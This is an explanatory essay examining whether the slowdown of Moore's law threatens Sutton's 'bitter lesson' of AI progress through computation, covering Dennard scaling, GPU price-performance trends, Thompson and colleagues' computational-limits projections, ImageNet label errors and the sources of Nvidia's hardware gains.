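# Whether the end of Moore's law threatens AI progress by search and learning

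## Sutton's argument and what Moore's law says

The computer scientist Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that across seventy years of artificial intelligence research, methods that use ever more computation have beaten methods that encode what human experts know. He gave the falling cost of computation as the reason. The lesson was bitter for colleagues who had spent years encoding expert knowledge.

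For decades computation got cheaper while chipmakers kept pace with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny electronic switches that make up a processor) on a chip doubles about every two years. That doubling has since slowed. The end of Moore's law would threaten AI progress if that progress depended on cheap computation and cheap computation depended on Moore's law. But cheap computation depends less on Moore's law than it might seem, and Sutton was careful in how he described the connection.

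### The essay and its four cases

Sutton's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, so "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project" far more of it becomes available.
2. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a domain into a system gain at first. Later the gains level off, and the added machinery makes it harder to put more computation to use.
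3. General-purpose methods, which build in little knowledge of their domain, keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that general-purpose methods work best in the long run, and that researchers should build in only methods that can discover things, not what people have already discovered.

Sutton judges that two families of methods, search and learning, "seem to scale arbitrarily". Search means responding to a problem by generating and evaluating many candidate answers, as a chess program does when it tries out sequences of moves. Learning means adjusting a system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using data or experience. Engineers can use more computation in either one without a new idea about the domain, by examining more candidates or training on more examples. Sutton bases his judgement on the historical record and does not prove that either family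 improves without limit.

Sutton cites four cases. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by deep search on special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how strong players think. Early Go programmers also used human knowledge to avoid searching, but Go programs succeeded about twenty years after Deep Blue by combining large-scale search with learning from games they played against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer a likely sequence of speech sounds from a recording. Deep learning later took this trend further. In computer vision, neural networks trained on large collections of images displaced programs that looked for edges,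 cylinders and other hand-chosen features.

Progress in computer vision can be measured with ImageNet, an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) reports that the winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-engineered features and had error rates above 25%. A neural network cut the rate to 16% in 2012, and by 2017 the winning rate was 2.3%, compared with roughly 5% for a person with about twenty hours of practice. Jeff Dean, who leads AI research at Google, also describes a history that supports Sutton's causal claim more directly than the contest does. Many of the key ideas behind these networks date from the 1960s to the 1990s. Interest surged in the late 1980s and then faded because the computers of the time could handle only toy-sized problems. The old ideas worked on realistic problems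 only after two more decades of hardware improvements.

Chess is a less clear example, because Deep Blue combined search with human knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but as the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay, it also scored those positions with about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One feature was the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, which Deep Blue's designers considered critical to the second game of the 1997 match. Two decades later, DeepMind's program AlphaZero gave a purer demonstration. It started from only the rules of chess, with no hand-made features, and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.

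Sutton's conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "in the long run". He gives no date by which the general method should overtake the specialised one, and a researcher planning the next five years needs one. Some human knowledge also remains in the winning systems. Sutton concedes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems in lattice field theory, a branch of particle physics, that are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers build in the known symmetries. Sutton's argument fits the record best where people cannot write their knowledge down precisely, as with speech and photographs.

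### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and price-performance

Sutton attributes the growth of computation to "Moore's law, or rather its generalization", by which he means the exponentially falling cost per unit of computation. Much of the later dispute depends on the difference between Moore's law and this generalization.

Moore's law was originally a claim about economics as much as about density. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, made it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each of them cheaper, until defects spoil so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching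 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

Ten years later, by then at Intel, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Cleverer design of circuits and devices had contributed the most, a factor of about 100, while finer lines had contributed a factor of 32 and larger chips a factor of 20. Moore thought cleverer design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he forecast that the pace would slow by the end of the decade to a doubling every two years, the figure people quote today.

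The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *The End of Moore's Law* that Moore counted all components, while later writers counted only transistors. He adds that people also applied the name to doublings of switching speed, memory and disk space. Intel's *Press Kit* describes the transistor count as doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Strictly, though, Moore's law concerns only the count.

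Putting more transistors on a chip makes computation cheaper only if the chip's price doesn't rise in proportion and all the transistors can run at full speed without overheating. For a long time, the heat stayed manageable because of a regularity called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power that a switching transistor draws is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former length and the voltage falls in step, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its former value, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and the transistor can switch about 1.43 times as fast. Its power therefore falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about 0.49, of what it was. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of its former area, so power per unit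 of chip area stays the same. Engineers could therefore fit about twice as many transistors in the same area, each of them faster, without producing more heat.

Around 2006, voltages could no longer fall in step with transistor size. If the voltage stays constant when a transistor's area halves, the transistor uses the same power in half the area, so the heat per unit of area doubles. To limit this heat, chip designers had to give up much of the extra speed that smaller transistors offered. Moore's law continued, but doubling the number of transistors no longer brought the same gain in computation.

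Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures price-performance as the number of calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train most AI systems. The figure leaves out electricity and cooling, which Sutton's "cost per unit of computation" presumably includes. This omission has mattered more since the end of Dennard scaling.

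Transistor count and price-performance can move in opposite directions, as a made-up example shows:

| Chip | Transistors | Price | Operations per second | Operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 billion | $10,000 | 100 trillion | 10 billion |
| Same count, simpler arithmetic | 50 billion | $10,000 | 300 trillion | 30 billion |
| Double the count, dearer and limited by heat | 100 billion | $20,000 | 150 trillion | 7.5 billion |

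In the middle row, price-performance has tripled even though Moore's law has stopped. In the bottom row, Moore's law still holds, but a dollar buys a quarter less computation than before.

The middle row is plausible because neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, and a circuit that multiplies less precise numbers is much smaller. Dean explains that a multiplier for the standard 32-bit number format needs 576 small circuits called full adders, while one for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google designed for machine learning, needs 64. Designers can therefore fit more multipliers into the same area and power limit without shrinking the transistors. Real chips usually combine smaller transistors with design improvements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation,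 and delivers about 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

The trend Sutton describes also began before Moore's law. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2001) estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001, after a century of small gains. AI Impacts, a research group, compared several such studies and found that they agreed fairly well on a tenfold gain about every five years since the 1940s, although they used different measures. The trend therefore began before integrated circuits, which date from around 1960. This is some reason to think that it can outlive any one way of building computers, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because Nordhaus's series stops in 2001, when Dennard scaling still held, and the gains came from integrated circuits for most of the period it covers.

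Sutton's argument depends on how fast the cost of computation falls as well as on whether it falls. If computation per dollar grows by 55% a year, a fixed budget buys nine times as much after five years, and a researcher who ignores the change will probably regret it before the project is over. At 10% a year, the budget buys only 1.6 times as much after five years, and a tenfold gain takes 24 years, which is most of a career rather than the length of a project. The cost would still fall exponentially, and general-purpose methods might still win in the end, but building in human knowledge would be the sensible choice for much longer.

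Total computation used is a third quantity, and it can grow faster than the other two because people can spend more. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 for the leading language models, while chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 leaves a factor of more than 3 a year that better performance per dollar does not explain. Much of what looks like Sutton's trend in recent years has therefore come from increased spending.

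### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

People who think that AI research should change direction often say that present systems are inefficient. They may mean poor sample efficiency, where a learner needs many examples or trials to reach a given performance, or poor compute efficiency, where a method needs many operations to reach it.

Suppose that two systems learn to recognise a species of bird equally well. System A processes a million photographs once each, using a billion operations per photograph, for a total of 10¹⁵ operations. System B needs only a thousand photographs but processes each one 100,000 times in altered versions (cropped, rotated, recoloured), again using a billion operations each time, for a total of 10¹⁷. System B is a thousand times more sample-efficient than A but a hundred times less compute-efficient, so it suits a laboratory that is short of photographs,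 while A suits one that is short of chips.

The distinction matters to anyone who hopes that expensive computation will push researchers toward machines that learn as people do. People can learn many things from very few examples. If a machine could match them only by using much more computation on each example, scarce computation would be a reason to avoid that kind of learning.

### The questions in dispute

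Whether the end of Moore's law threatens AI progress by search and learning depends on three questions. Will computation stop getting cheaper? If it does, would progress stop too? Would a shortage of computation redirect research toward systems that learn from few examples?

One view is that slower progress in chips will hold AI back. Brooks argued this in *A Better Lesson*, within days of Sutton's essay, citing slowing chip improvement and rising power consumption. Another view is that computation will keep getting cheaper without denser transistors, much as it did in the period that Coyle and Hampton (2023) studied in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. The cost of computation kept falling rapidly in that period, though more slowly from the mid-2010s. A third view is that scarce computation would turn research toward human-like learning from a handful of examples or from direct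 experience. Sutton has favoured this direction in his later criticism of language models.

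## The view that slower chips will hold AI back

In his 2019 reply to Sutton, Brooks wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year toward twenty. Over a decade, doubling every year increases computing power by a factor of about 1,000, while doubling every twenty years increases it by 41%.

Brooks was also worried about power. Since the end of Dennard scaling, better performance has meant higher power consumption, which matters most for machines that carry their own power supply. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs about 20. Brooks thought many small robots would not have enough power to run a trained network, let alone train one.

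A reader of Brooks's blog suggested comparing energy instead of power, since a person may need 10,000 hours to master a skill, while a machine trains in hours or days. A brain running at 20 watts uses 200 kilowatt-hours in that time, which a 2,500-watt computer uses in 80 hours. Brooks answered that 10,000 hours is what it takes to become an expert, and that children learn many concepts in seconds. The reader's comparison also covers only the energy used in learning, and the car still needs its 2,500 watts for as long as it drives.

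Brooks concluded that researchers should account for all the resources a solution uses, including electricity and the human ingenuity that goes into designing networks and training data, as well as its carbon emissions. He also thought that training was becoming too expensive for individuals and even large university departments. He did not estimate how much AI progress would slow.

### How much computation better performance needs

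Slower chips would matter little if each improvement in AI needed only slightly more computation. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, argued that it needs vastly more. They began with a theoretical lower bound:

1. Deep networks benefit from having more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the number of examples.
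2. The cost of training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. It therefore grows at least as the square of the number of examples.
3. According to statistical theory, a model's typical error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many examples.
4. If performance P means one divided by the error, then n grows as P² and computation grows as n², or P⁴.

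Halving the error thus takes four times the examples, four times the parameters and sixteen times the computation. Thompson and colleagues describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its starting point does not fit every system. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had fewer parameters (175 billion) than tokens, or words and word fragments, of training text (300 to 400 billion), according to *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. However, computation still grows as the fourth power of the improvement if parameters and data grow in proportion.

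Thompson and colleagues attribute this heavy use of computation to the models' flexibility, which they illustrate with a simulation in which only ten of 1,000 candidate variables affect the outcome. A model restricted to those ten needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy, while a model with all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation, here a penalty that pushes useless parameters to zero, cut the 1,500 observations to 175 but saved much less computation. A model with nine of the right variables and one wrong one, representing an imperfect human expert, did well at first and then stopped improving. This matches the pattern Sutton described, and the simulation adds an estimate of how much data a general method can need.

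To see how computation had grown in practice, the group collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text). Few of the papers reported how much computation they used, so the samples were small. The main ImageNet estimate used 51 models, and the others used between 13 and 33 each.

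For ImageNet, they counted the operations in a single pass through the network and found that computation had grown as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. With an exponent of 9, halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much computation. They also estimated the computation used in training by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and running time. The exponents were then about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for the other three tasks. With an exponent of 50, halving the error takes about 10¹⁵ times as much computation, so extra computation had brought very little improvement on those three tasks.

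Computation had nevertheless grown about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. Moving to GPUs had increased it about 35-fold in total, and much of the rest came from running more machines for longer. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, trained on two GPUs for five to six days. In 2019 an image classifier called NoisyStudent trained for six days on about 1,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Buying more chips raises the cost about as fast as it raises the computation, and Thompson and colleagues argued that this could not go on for long.

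### A projection worked through

In 2020 the best ImageNet error rate was 11.5%, counting only a program's first guess. (The contest results described earlier are lower because they allow five guesses.) Thompson and colleagues estimated what it would take to reach 5%. With an exponent of 14, cutting the error by a factor of 11.5 ÷ 5, or 2.3, takes 2.3¹⁴, or about 116,000, times as much computation. They estimated that the 11.5% result took about 10²³ operations and cost $1 million, so reaching 5% would take about 10²⁸ operations and cost $100 billion on the hardware of the time. They estimated that this would emit about 10¹⁰ pounds, or 4.5 million tonnes, of carbon dioxide. An error rate of 1% would cost $10²⁰, roughly a million times the world's annual economic output.

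The result depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Extra computation for 5% error | Cost, starting from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Theoretical lower bound | 28 times | $28 million |
| 9 | Operations per pass | 1,800 times | $1.8 billion |
| 14 | Processors, speed and running time | 116,000 times | $116 billion |

The exponent of 14 is very uncertain because it comes from only 13 models. Moving the fitted slope by one standard error in either direction gives exponents from about 11 to 20, and increases in computation of about 10,000 to 17 million times. Thompson and colleagues also tried a formula in which computation grows exponentially with performance. It fitted about as well as the power law and put the cost of reaching the 5% target at $10¹⁹.

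They did not expect anyone to spend that much, and gave the figures to show how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable, and that researchers would have to make deep learning much more efficient or turn to other methods.

### The Transistor Cliff

Thompson and colleagues priced their projections on existing hardware. The Asterisk essay also forecast the hardware, and predicted that transistors would stop shrinking around 2029 or 2030, for two reasons. First, a smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, and eventually random heat motion is enough to switch it by accident. A 2015 estimate puts this limit at a gate (the part that controls the current) 4 to 5 nanometres long, and the essay predicted that the industry would reach it by 2030. Second, chipmakers print circuits with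 ultraviolet light, which cannot resolve details much finer than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's international planning body, expected that technique to reach its limit around 2029.

The essay treats training compute as the product of training time, the number of processor cores, the speed of each core, and the share of time the cores are busy. Training runs already took months, so time could not grow much. In the pessimistic scenario, chip speed rises a hundredfold by 2030 and then stops improving. Continuing the recent growth of the largest models would take about 1,000 times as much computation by 2030, so developers would have to buy many more chips. In a more hopeful scenario, chipmakers stack transistors in layers and keep Moore's law going until 2040, for a gain of about 100,000 times.

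The essay's lowest estimate of how much training compute can grow is based on memory speed. Over twenty years, chips had become 90,000 times faster at arithmetic but only thirty times faster at fetching data from memory. A six-month training run whose processors are busy 60% of the time spends about two and a half months moving data. If developers let that time no more than double, training compute can grow by a factor of only 3 by 2030 and 17 by 2040, by the essay's calculation. Those factors are close to the growth of memory speed alone. Thirtyfold growth in twenty years is about 18.5% a year, which compounds to a factor of 3.3 over seven years and 18 over seventeen. Allowing the transfer time to double should roughly double both limits.

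The essay suggests that GPT-5 would arrive in 2040 in that scenario. But it also describes ways to ease the memory limit, such as faster stacked memory and FlashAttention, which reduces how often a model accesses memory and tripled GPT-2's training speed. If such methods eased the limit by a factor of ten or more, training compute could again grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by 2030. The essay also allows that better algorithms could keep improving AI even if training compute stopped growing.

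### How the hardware forecasts have fared

The chips that train AI have not slowed to the twenty-year doubling that Brooks reported. Nvidia's GB300 is a 200-fold gain over its P100, achieved in less than ten years, so the chips doubled at least once every sixteen months. The gain per dollar was 37-fold, a doubling about every two years. Brooks did not say which chips the architects had in mind, so the figure may have been reasonable for other processors. He was right about who could pay, since by 2023, as the Asterisk essay noted, only a few organisations had the budget to train the largest models.

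It is too early to judge the essay's date for the end of shrinking, but its prediction of how much memory would limit growth has already proved wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the computation going into AI models grows fivefold a year, which implies a 125-fold increase in the three years after 2023. The essay allowed for only a threefold increase by 2030. Its limit was probably too low because each additional chip has its own memory. A thousand chips working in parallel can fetch about a thousand times as much data per second as one, although they also spend time communicating with each other.

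### How the benchmark projections have fared

In July 2022 Thompson and colleagues revised their paper, using 1,527 papers and more recent results. Three of the benchmarks allow a direct comparison:

| Benchmark | Best error in 2020 edition | Best error in 2022 edition | Target | Projected cost in 2020 | Projected cost in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 9.0% | 5% | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ |
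| MS COCO (object detection) | 46.7% | 38.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10⁶ |
| CoNLL 2003 (names in text) | 6.5% | 5.4% | 2% | $10³⁵ | $10²² |

Nobody had reached any of the three targets by then. But the projected cost of reaching the object-detection target had fallen by a factor of a billion in two years, mainly because the estimated exponent had dropped from around 50 to 16. Projections that change this much with two more years of data are no guide to what reaching a target will cost.

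The ImageNet target remains unmet. The record of 91.0% accuracy dates from May 2022. It still led the rankings in a January 2026 copy of OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet* and in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), updated in May 2026. Four years without a new record look like the stagnation that Thompson and colleagues predicted.

A more likely explanation is that many of ImageNet's official labels are wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of its test images, covering 625 of the 1,000 categories, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. Almost 10% of the images had the wrong official label even though a correct one was available, and another 4% fitted none of the categories. A program that labelled every image correctly would therefore be marked wrong on almost one image in ten. To reach 5% error on these categories,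 a program would have to reproduce some of the official mistakes.

EVA-02, the best system that Kisel and colleagues tested, had an error rate of 3.6% on images where the new annotators chose a single label that matched the official one. That is below the 5% target, but these images are easier because they exclude the disputed ones and most of the wildlife categories that only experts can tell apart.

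Wrong labels also make extra computation look less useful than it is. Suppose that, under the fourth-power rule, 16 times the computation cuts a system's true error from 10% to 5%, and that wrong labels add five percentage points to both measurements. The measured error then falls only from 15% to 10%, and anyone calculating the exponent from those two results would get nearly 7 instead of 4.

### Where the ImageNet projection went wrong

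In 2020 the 5% target was projected to need about 116,000 times the computation of the best existing result. By 2022 Thompson and colleagues had lowered the estimate to 567 times, a reduction by a factor of about 200. Two changes contributed about equally. First, more data lowered the exponent from 14 to 10.8, which would have made the original projection about 14 times smaller. Second, the best error rate fell from 11.5% to 9.0%. Under the new exponent, that improvement should have taken about 14 times as much computation, but the figure for the best result stayed at 10²³ operations, to the nearest power of ten. Better algorithms probably explain most of that difference, although rounding and the refitting of the formula may account for some of it. Cheaper chips had no visible effect, since both editions put the cost of 10²³ operations at about $1 million.

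The effect of better algorithms is easier to see by comparing two record-setting systems with the same network design. NoisyStudent had an error rate of 11.6%, and a later system, Meta Pseudo Labels, reached 9.8%. Meta Pseudo Labels trained for eleven days on 2,048 TPU cores (two to a chip), about the same amount of hardware that NoisyStudent used for six days, so the improvement took about 1.8 times the computation. The projected increase for the same improvement is about 11 times with an exponent of 14 and about 4.6 times with an exponent of 9. One pair of record-holders cannot establish a trend, but here a better training method replaced much of the computation that was projected to be necessary.

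In both editions, Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic progress were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in computation, but they left this out of the projected costs. At that rate, algorithms alone would close the 100,000-fold gap of 2020 in fifteen years, or in six for a developer willing to spend $1 billion instead of $1 million. Thompson and colleagues doubted that the rate would hold for the most advanced systems, and thought that finding better algorithms might take more computation. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) surveyed more than 200 papers on making training more efficient by changing the algorithm.

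In July 2020, the writer Gwern objected that *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* had estimated the exponent from scattered results in the literature and ignored controlled experiments, in which researchers enlarge one design and measure the effect. Gwern was commenting on a post about the preprint on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

In the 2022 edition, Thompson and colleagues discuss such experiments and argue that they can mislead. If the small versions of a design perform badly, enlarging it will seem to bring rapid gains. The NASNet family of networks had an exponent of only 5.3. If that trend continued, a NASNet with the computation of one of the largest vision models would have an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the record. Nobody had reported such a result, and Thompson and colleagues took this as a sign that the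 trend does not continue. The example is weaker than it seemed in 2022, because even a program that labelled every image correctly would have a measured error rate above 6.85%, at least in the categories that Kisel and colleagues checked. EfficientNet supports Thompson and colleagues' argument better. Networks of that family perform close to the best at most levels of computation, and their exponent was 12.3, almost the same as for the whole field.

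Even if the steep exponents were right, AI could still become more useful. The Asterisk essay cites OpenAI's 2020 measurements, in which ten times the computation lowered a language model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only about 11%. But GPT-2 tended to lapse into repetitive noise after about a paragraph, while the much larger GPT-3 reliably stayed on topic. Thompson and colleagues limited their 2022 analysis to tasks with exact right and wrong answers, which excluded systems that generate text. Their projections therefore missed some of the most important progress of the following years.

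### Whether spending only postponed the limit

Defenders of the view can accept much of this record and reply that spending postponed the limit without removing it. If spending has to supply all the growth in training compute that better chips don't, about 3.4-fold a year, the cost of the largest training run rises tenfold in less than two years. No company or government could keep that up for long. Thompson and colleagues pointed to weather prediction and oil exploration, where costs grew until many leading models needed some of the world's largest computers. Gabriel Manso, one of those colleagues, was still presenting the argument in 2024, at a session that the Computing Community Consortium (2024) summarised.

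Some evidence suggests that costs have already slowed growth in training compute. It grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019 and has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, although the two estimates cover different sets of models. Over six years, tenfold annual growth multiplies compute by a million, while fivefold growth multiplies it by about 16,000. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an extrapolation by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser in which training the largest model of 2026 would cost more than the economic output of the United States, which is far more than any developer has spent.

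The reply is right that spending cannot grow this fast forever, but that is a weaker claim than the original. In 2022 Thompson and colleagues still wrote that the growing need for computation would "soon be constraining". A limit that arrives at some unknown later date could still allow many more years of rapid progress. Thompson and colleagues had also predicted that expensive computation would push researchers toward more efficient methods, and defenders can fairly count better algorithms as a success for that prediction. But as those algorithms achieve more, AI progress depends less on faster chips.

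## The view that computation will keep getting cheaper without denser transistors

Chip designers can make computation cheaper without shrinking transistors. They can simplify the arithmetic, devote circuits to one kind of calculation, stack chips and connect thousands of them into one machine. People who take this view can accept that Moore's law is ending and still expect Sutton's trend to continue. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said for years that Moore's law is dead, and the AI chips Nvidia sells have kept getting much faster.

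The view is right about the recent past. Its weakness is that several of the methods that took over from shrinking work only once.

### The room left in hardware

In 2021, the past trend supported the view that transistors would keep shrinking. The number of transistors per square millimetre on the most advanced chips had doubled about every two and a half years for fifty years, despite long delays in new manufacturing equipment. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the industry's planning document, forecast that shrinking would continue until about 2028. By then, a square millimetre would hold about a billion transistors, 20 times as many as in Nvidia's 2021 GPUs.

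After that, chipmakers could stack these transistors in layers. A chip 30 millimetres square with 100 layers, each 40 micrometres thick, would be 4 millimetres tall and hold about 90 trillion transistors, over a thousand times as many as Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. Flash memory chips with 144 layers were already on sale in 2021.

Processors are harder to stack than flash memory. A memory chip uses only a few of its cells at a time, while a processor's transistors produce heat in every layer. A stack of 100 layers that each drew 700 watts, as an H100 does, would have to shed 70 kilowatts from a block smaller than a matchbox. Coolant can flow through channels inside a chip, but that adds to the cost. 100 layers also cost roughly 100 times as much as one unless the manufacturer can process many layers together, as flash makers do. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting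 cheaper, and stacking packs more transistors into a space without necessarily making each one cheaper.

Memory was already a problem in 2021. A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitor has to hold enough charge for the circuit to read, so manufacturers can make it narrower only by making it taller. Progress slowed sharply around 2010, and density now doubles only about once a decade. Optimists hoped that a new kind of memory would replace DRAM, for example one that stores bits in carbon nanotubes, but most of those projects have produced little news since. The industry has instead stacked ordinary DRAM chips next to the processor, an arrangement called high-bandwidth memory, and plans to build the memory cells themselves in three dimensions.

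Stacked memory is still improving. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's latest generation runs its data connections at 0.75 volts, down from 1.1. The energy needed to charge a wire varies with the square of the voltage, so each charge should take about 53% less energy.

The optimists were most accurate about connections between chips. Tesla's supercomputer design, which used wafer-sized tiles, failed, but other companies have linked ordinary GPUs in ever larger numbers. By 2023 Nvidia could join up to 256 GPUs with its fastest links and tens of thousands with slower ones. These links allow larger machines but don't make each chip cheaper.

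### How far density has slowed

Transistor density has grown more slowly than the optimists expected. The densest chips on sale in late 2025 had only about 35% more transistors per square millimetre than the densest of late 2020. At the old pace they would have had about four times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 2020 chip was ahead of the trend and the next process node, 2 nm, was in production but not yet in any product. Density had also fallen this far behind before other major nodes. But TSMC and Intel promise less than 20% more on-chip memory per square millimetre from their new nodes, and such memory takes up much of the area of AI chips.

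The roadmap has also slipped. In 2021 it projected that half the distance between neighbouring wires would reach 8 nanometres in 2028, and it now gives 2033. It attributes the delay partly to other improvements that made finer wires less urgent. One is moving the wires that carry power to the back of the chip, so that circuits fit into less area without shrinking their parts. In its *2026 Compute Outlook Report*, the analysis firm TechInsights expected TSMC, Samsung and Intel to launch 2 nm processes in 2026 with both this feature and transistors whose gate surrounds the channel. The roadmap alone isn't enough to tell whether the delay means that shrinking is failing or that cheaper improvements came first.

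The longest record points to a slowdown. In *What's next for computing?*, Jonathan Koomey (2026), who studies the energy use of computers, writes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". He compared the number of transistors on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, with a line that doubles every two years from 1975 to 2025. The data come from a processor database that he and colleagues at MIT plan to release in November 2026. His graph leaves out GPUs, which have grown by different means.

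Other materials are far from ready to replace silicon. Some researchers build transistors from sheets a few atoms thick. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), the first microprocessor of this kind, built in 2017, had 115 transistors, and the latest ones have about as many as the Intel 4004 of 1971. They also run about 100 times slower than comparable silicon chips. If their transistor count doubled every two years, they would need about fifty years to match the H100's 80 billion.

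### How fast performance per dollar has grown

AI computation has kept getting cheaper during this slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It added up the performance of all the chips sold each quarter, across 24 kinds of AI chip, and divided by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation, so the best-selling chips count the most. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

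Performance here means the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't by itself improve performance on this measure, even if it doubles the chip's speed from 1,000 trillion to 2,000 trillion operations a second.

Lower precision can still raise the score if the chip is disproportionately fast at it. Nvidia's B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but only 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, so its score is about 56% higher in the 4-bit format. Some of the apparent progress in the newest chips may come from this imbalance, which helps only buyers whose models still work well with 4-bit arithmetic.

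The growth was also uneven. From early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year, because most buyers were getting the same chip, the H100, at a slowly falling price. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's table implies that Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. A trend fitted to three years with one such jump is weak evidence about the next generation.

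A longer record gives a similar rate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and fitted exponential trends:

| Measure | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed at 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 1.7 years |
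| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price at launch | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years |

The 16-bit speed of each year's fastest GPU grew by 69% a year. Intel's desktop processors improved only slightly faster in the late 1990s, when Moore's law and Dennard scaling both held. But unlike the earlier growth, the GPU growth came with higher prices and power use. The top model's power rating rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

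The per-dollar figures are less certain than the others. Nvidia seldom publishes prices for these chips, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave out about a third of the chips. They did not adjust for inflation, which makes the growth look slightly slower than it was. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the early part of the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds, and part of the 41% comes from the one-time switch from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds.

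Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with earlier Epoch AI estimates of about 30% a year, which cover a wider range of chips and treat matrix circuits separately. At 30% a year, computation becomes about 14 times cheaper over ten years, and at 49% it becomes about 54 times cheaper. Sutton's argument could hold at either rate.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated how much of this progress came from smaller transistors. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), the slides for a talk at a chip industry conference, he compared Nvidia's K20X of 2012 with the H100. The K20X performed about 4 trillion operations a second and the H100 about 4,000 trillion, when each runs a trained network in its fastest format. Dally divided the thousandfold gain into four factors. The last column below shows the share of the ten doublings that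 each factor supplied:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 10% |

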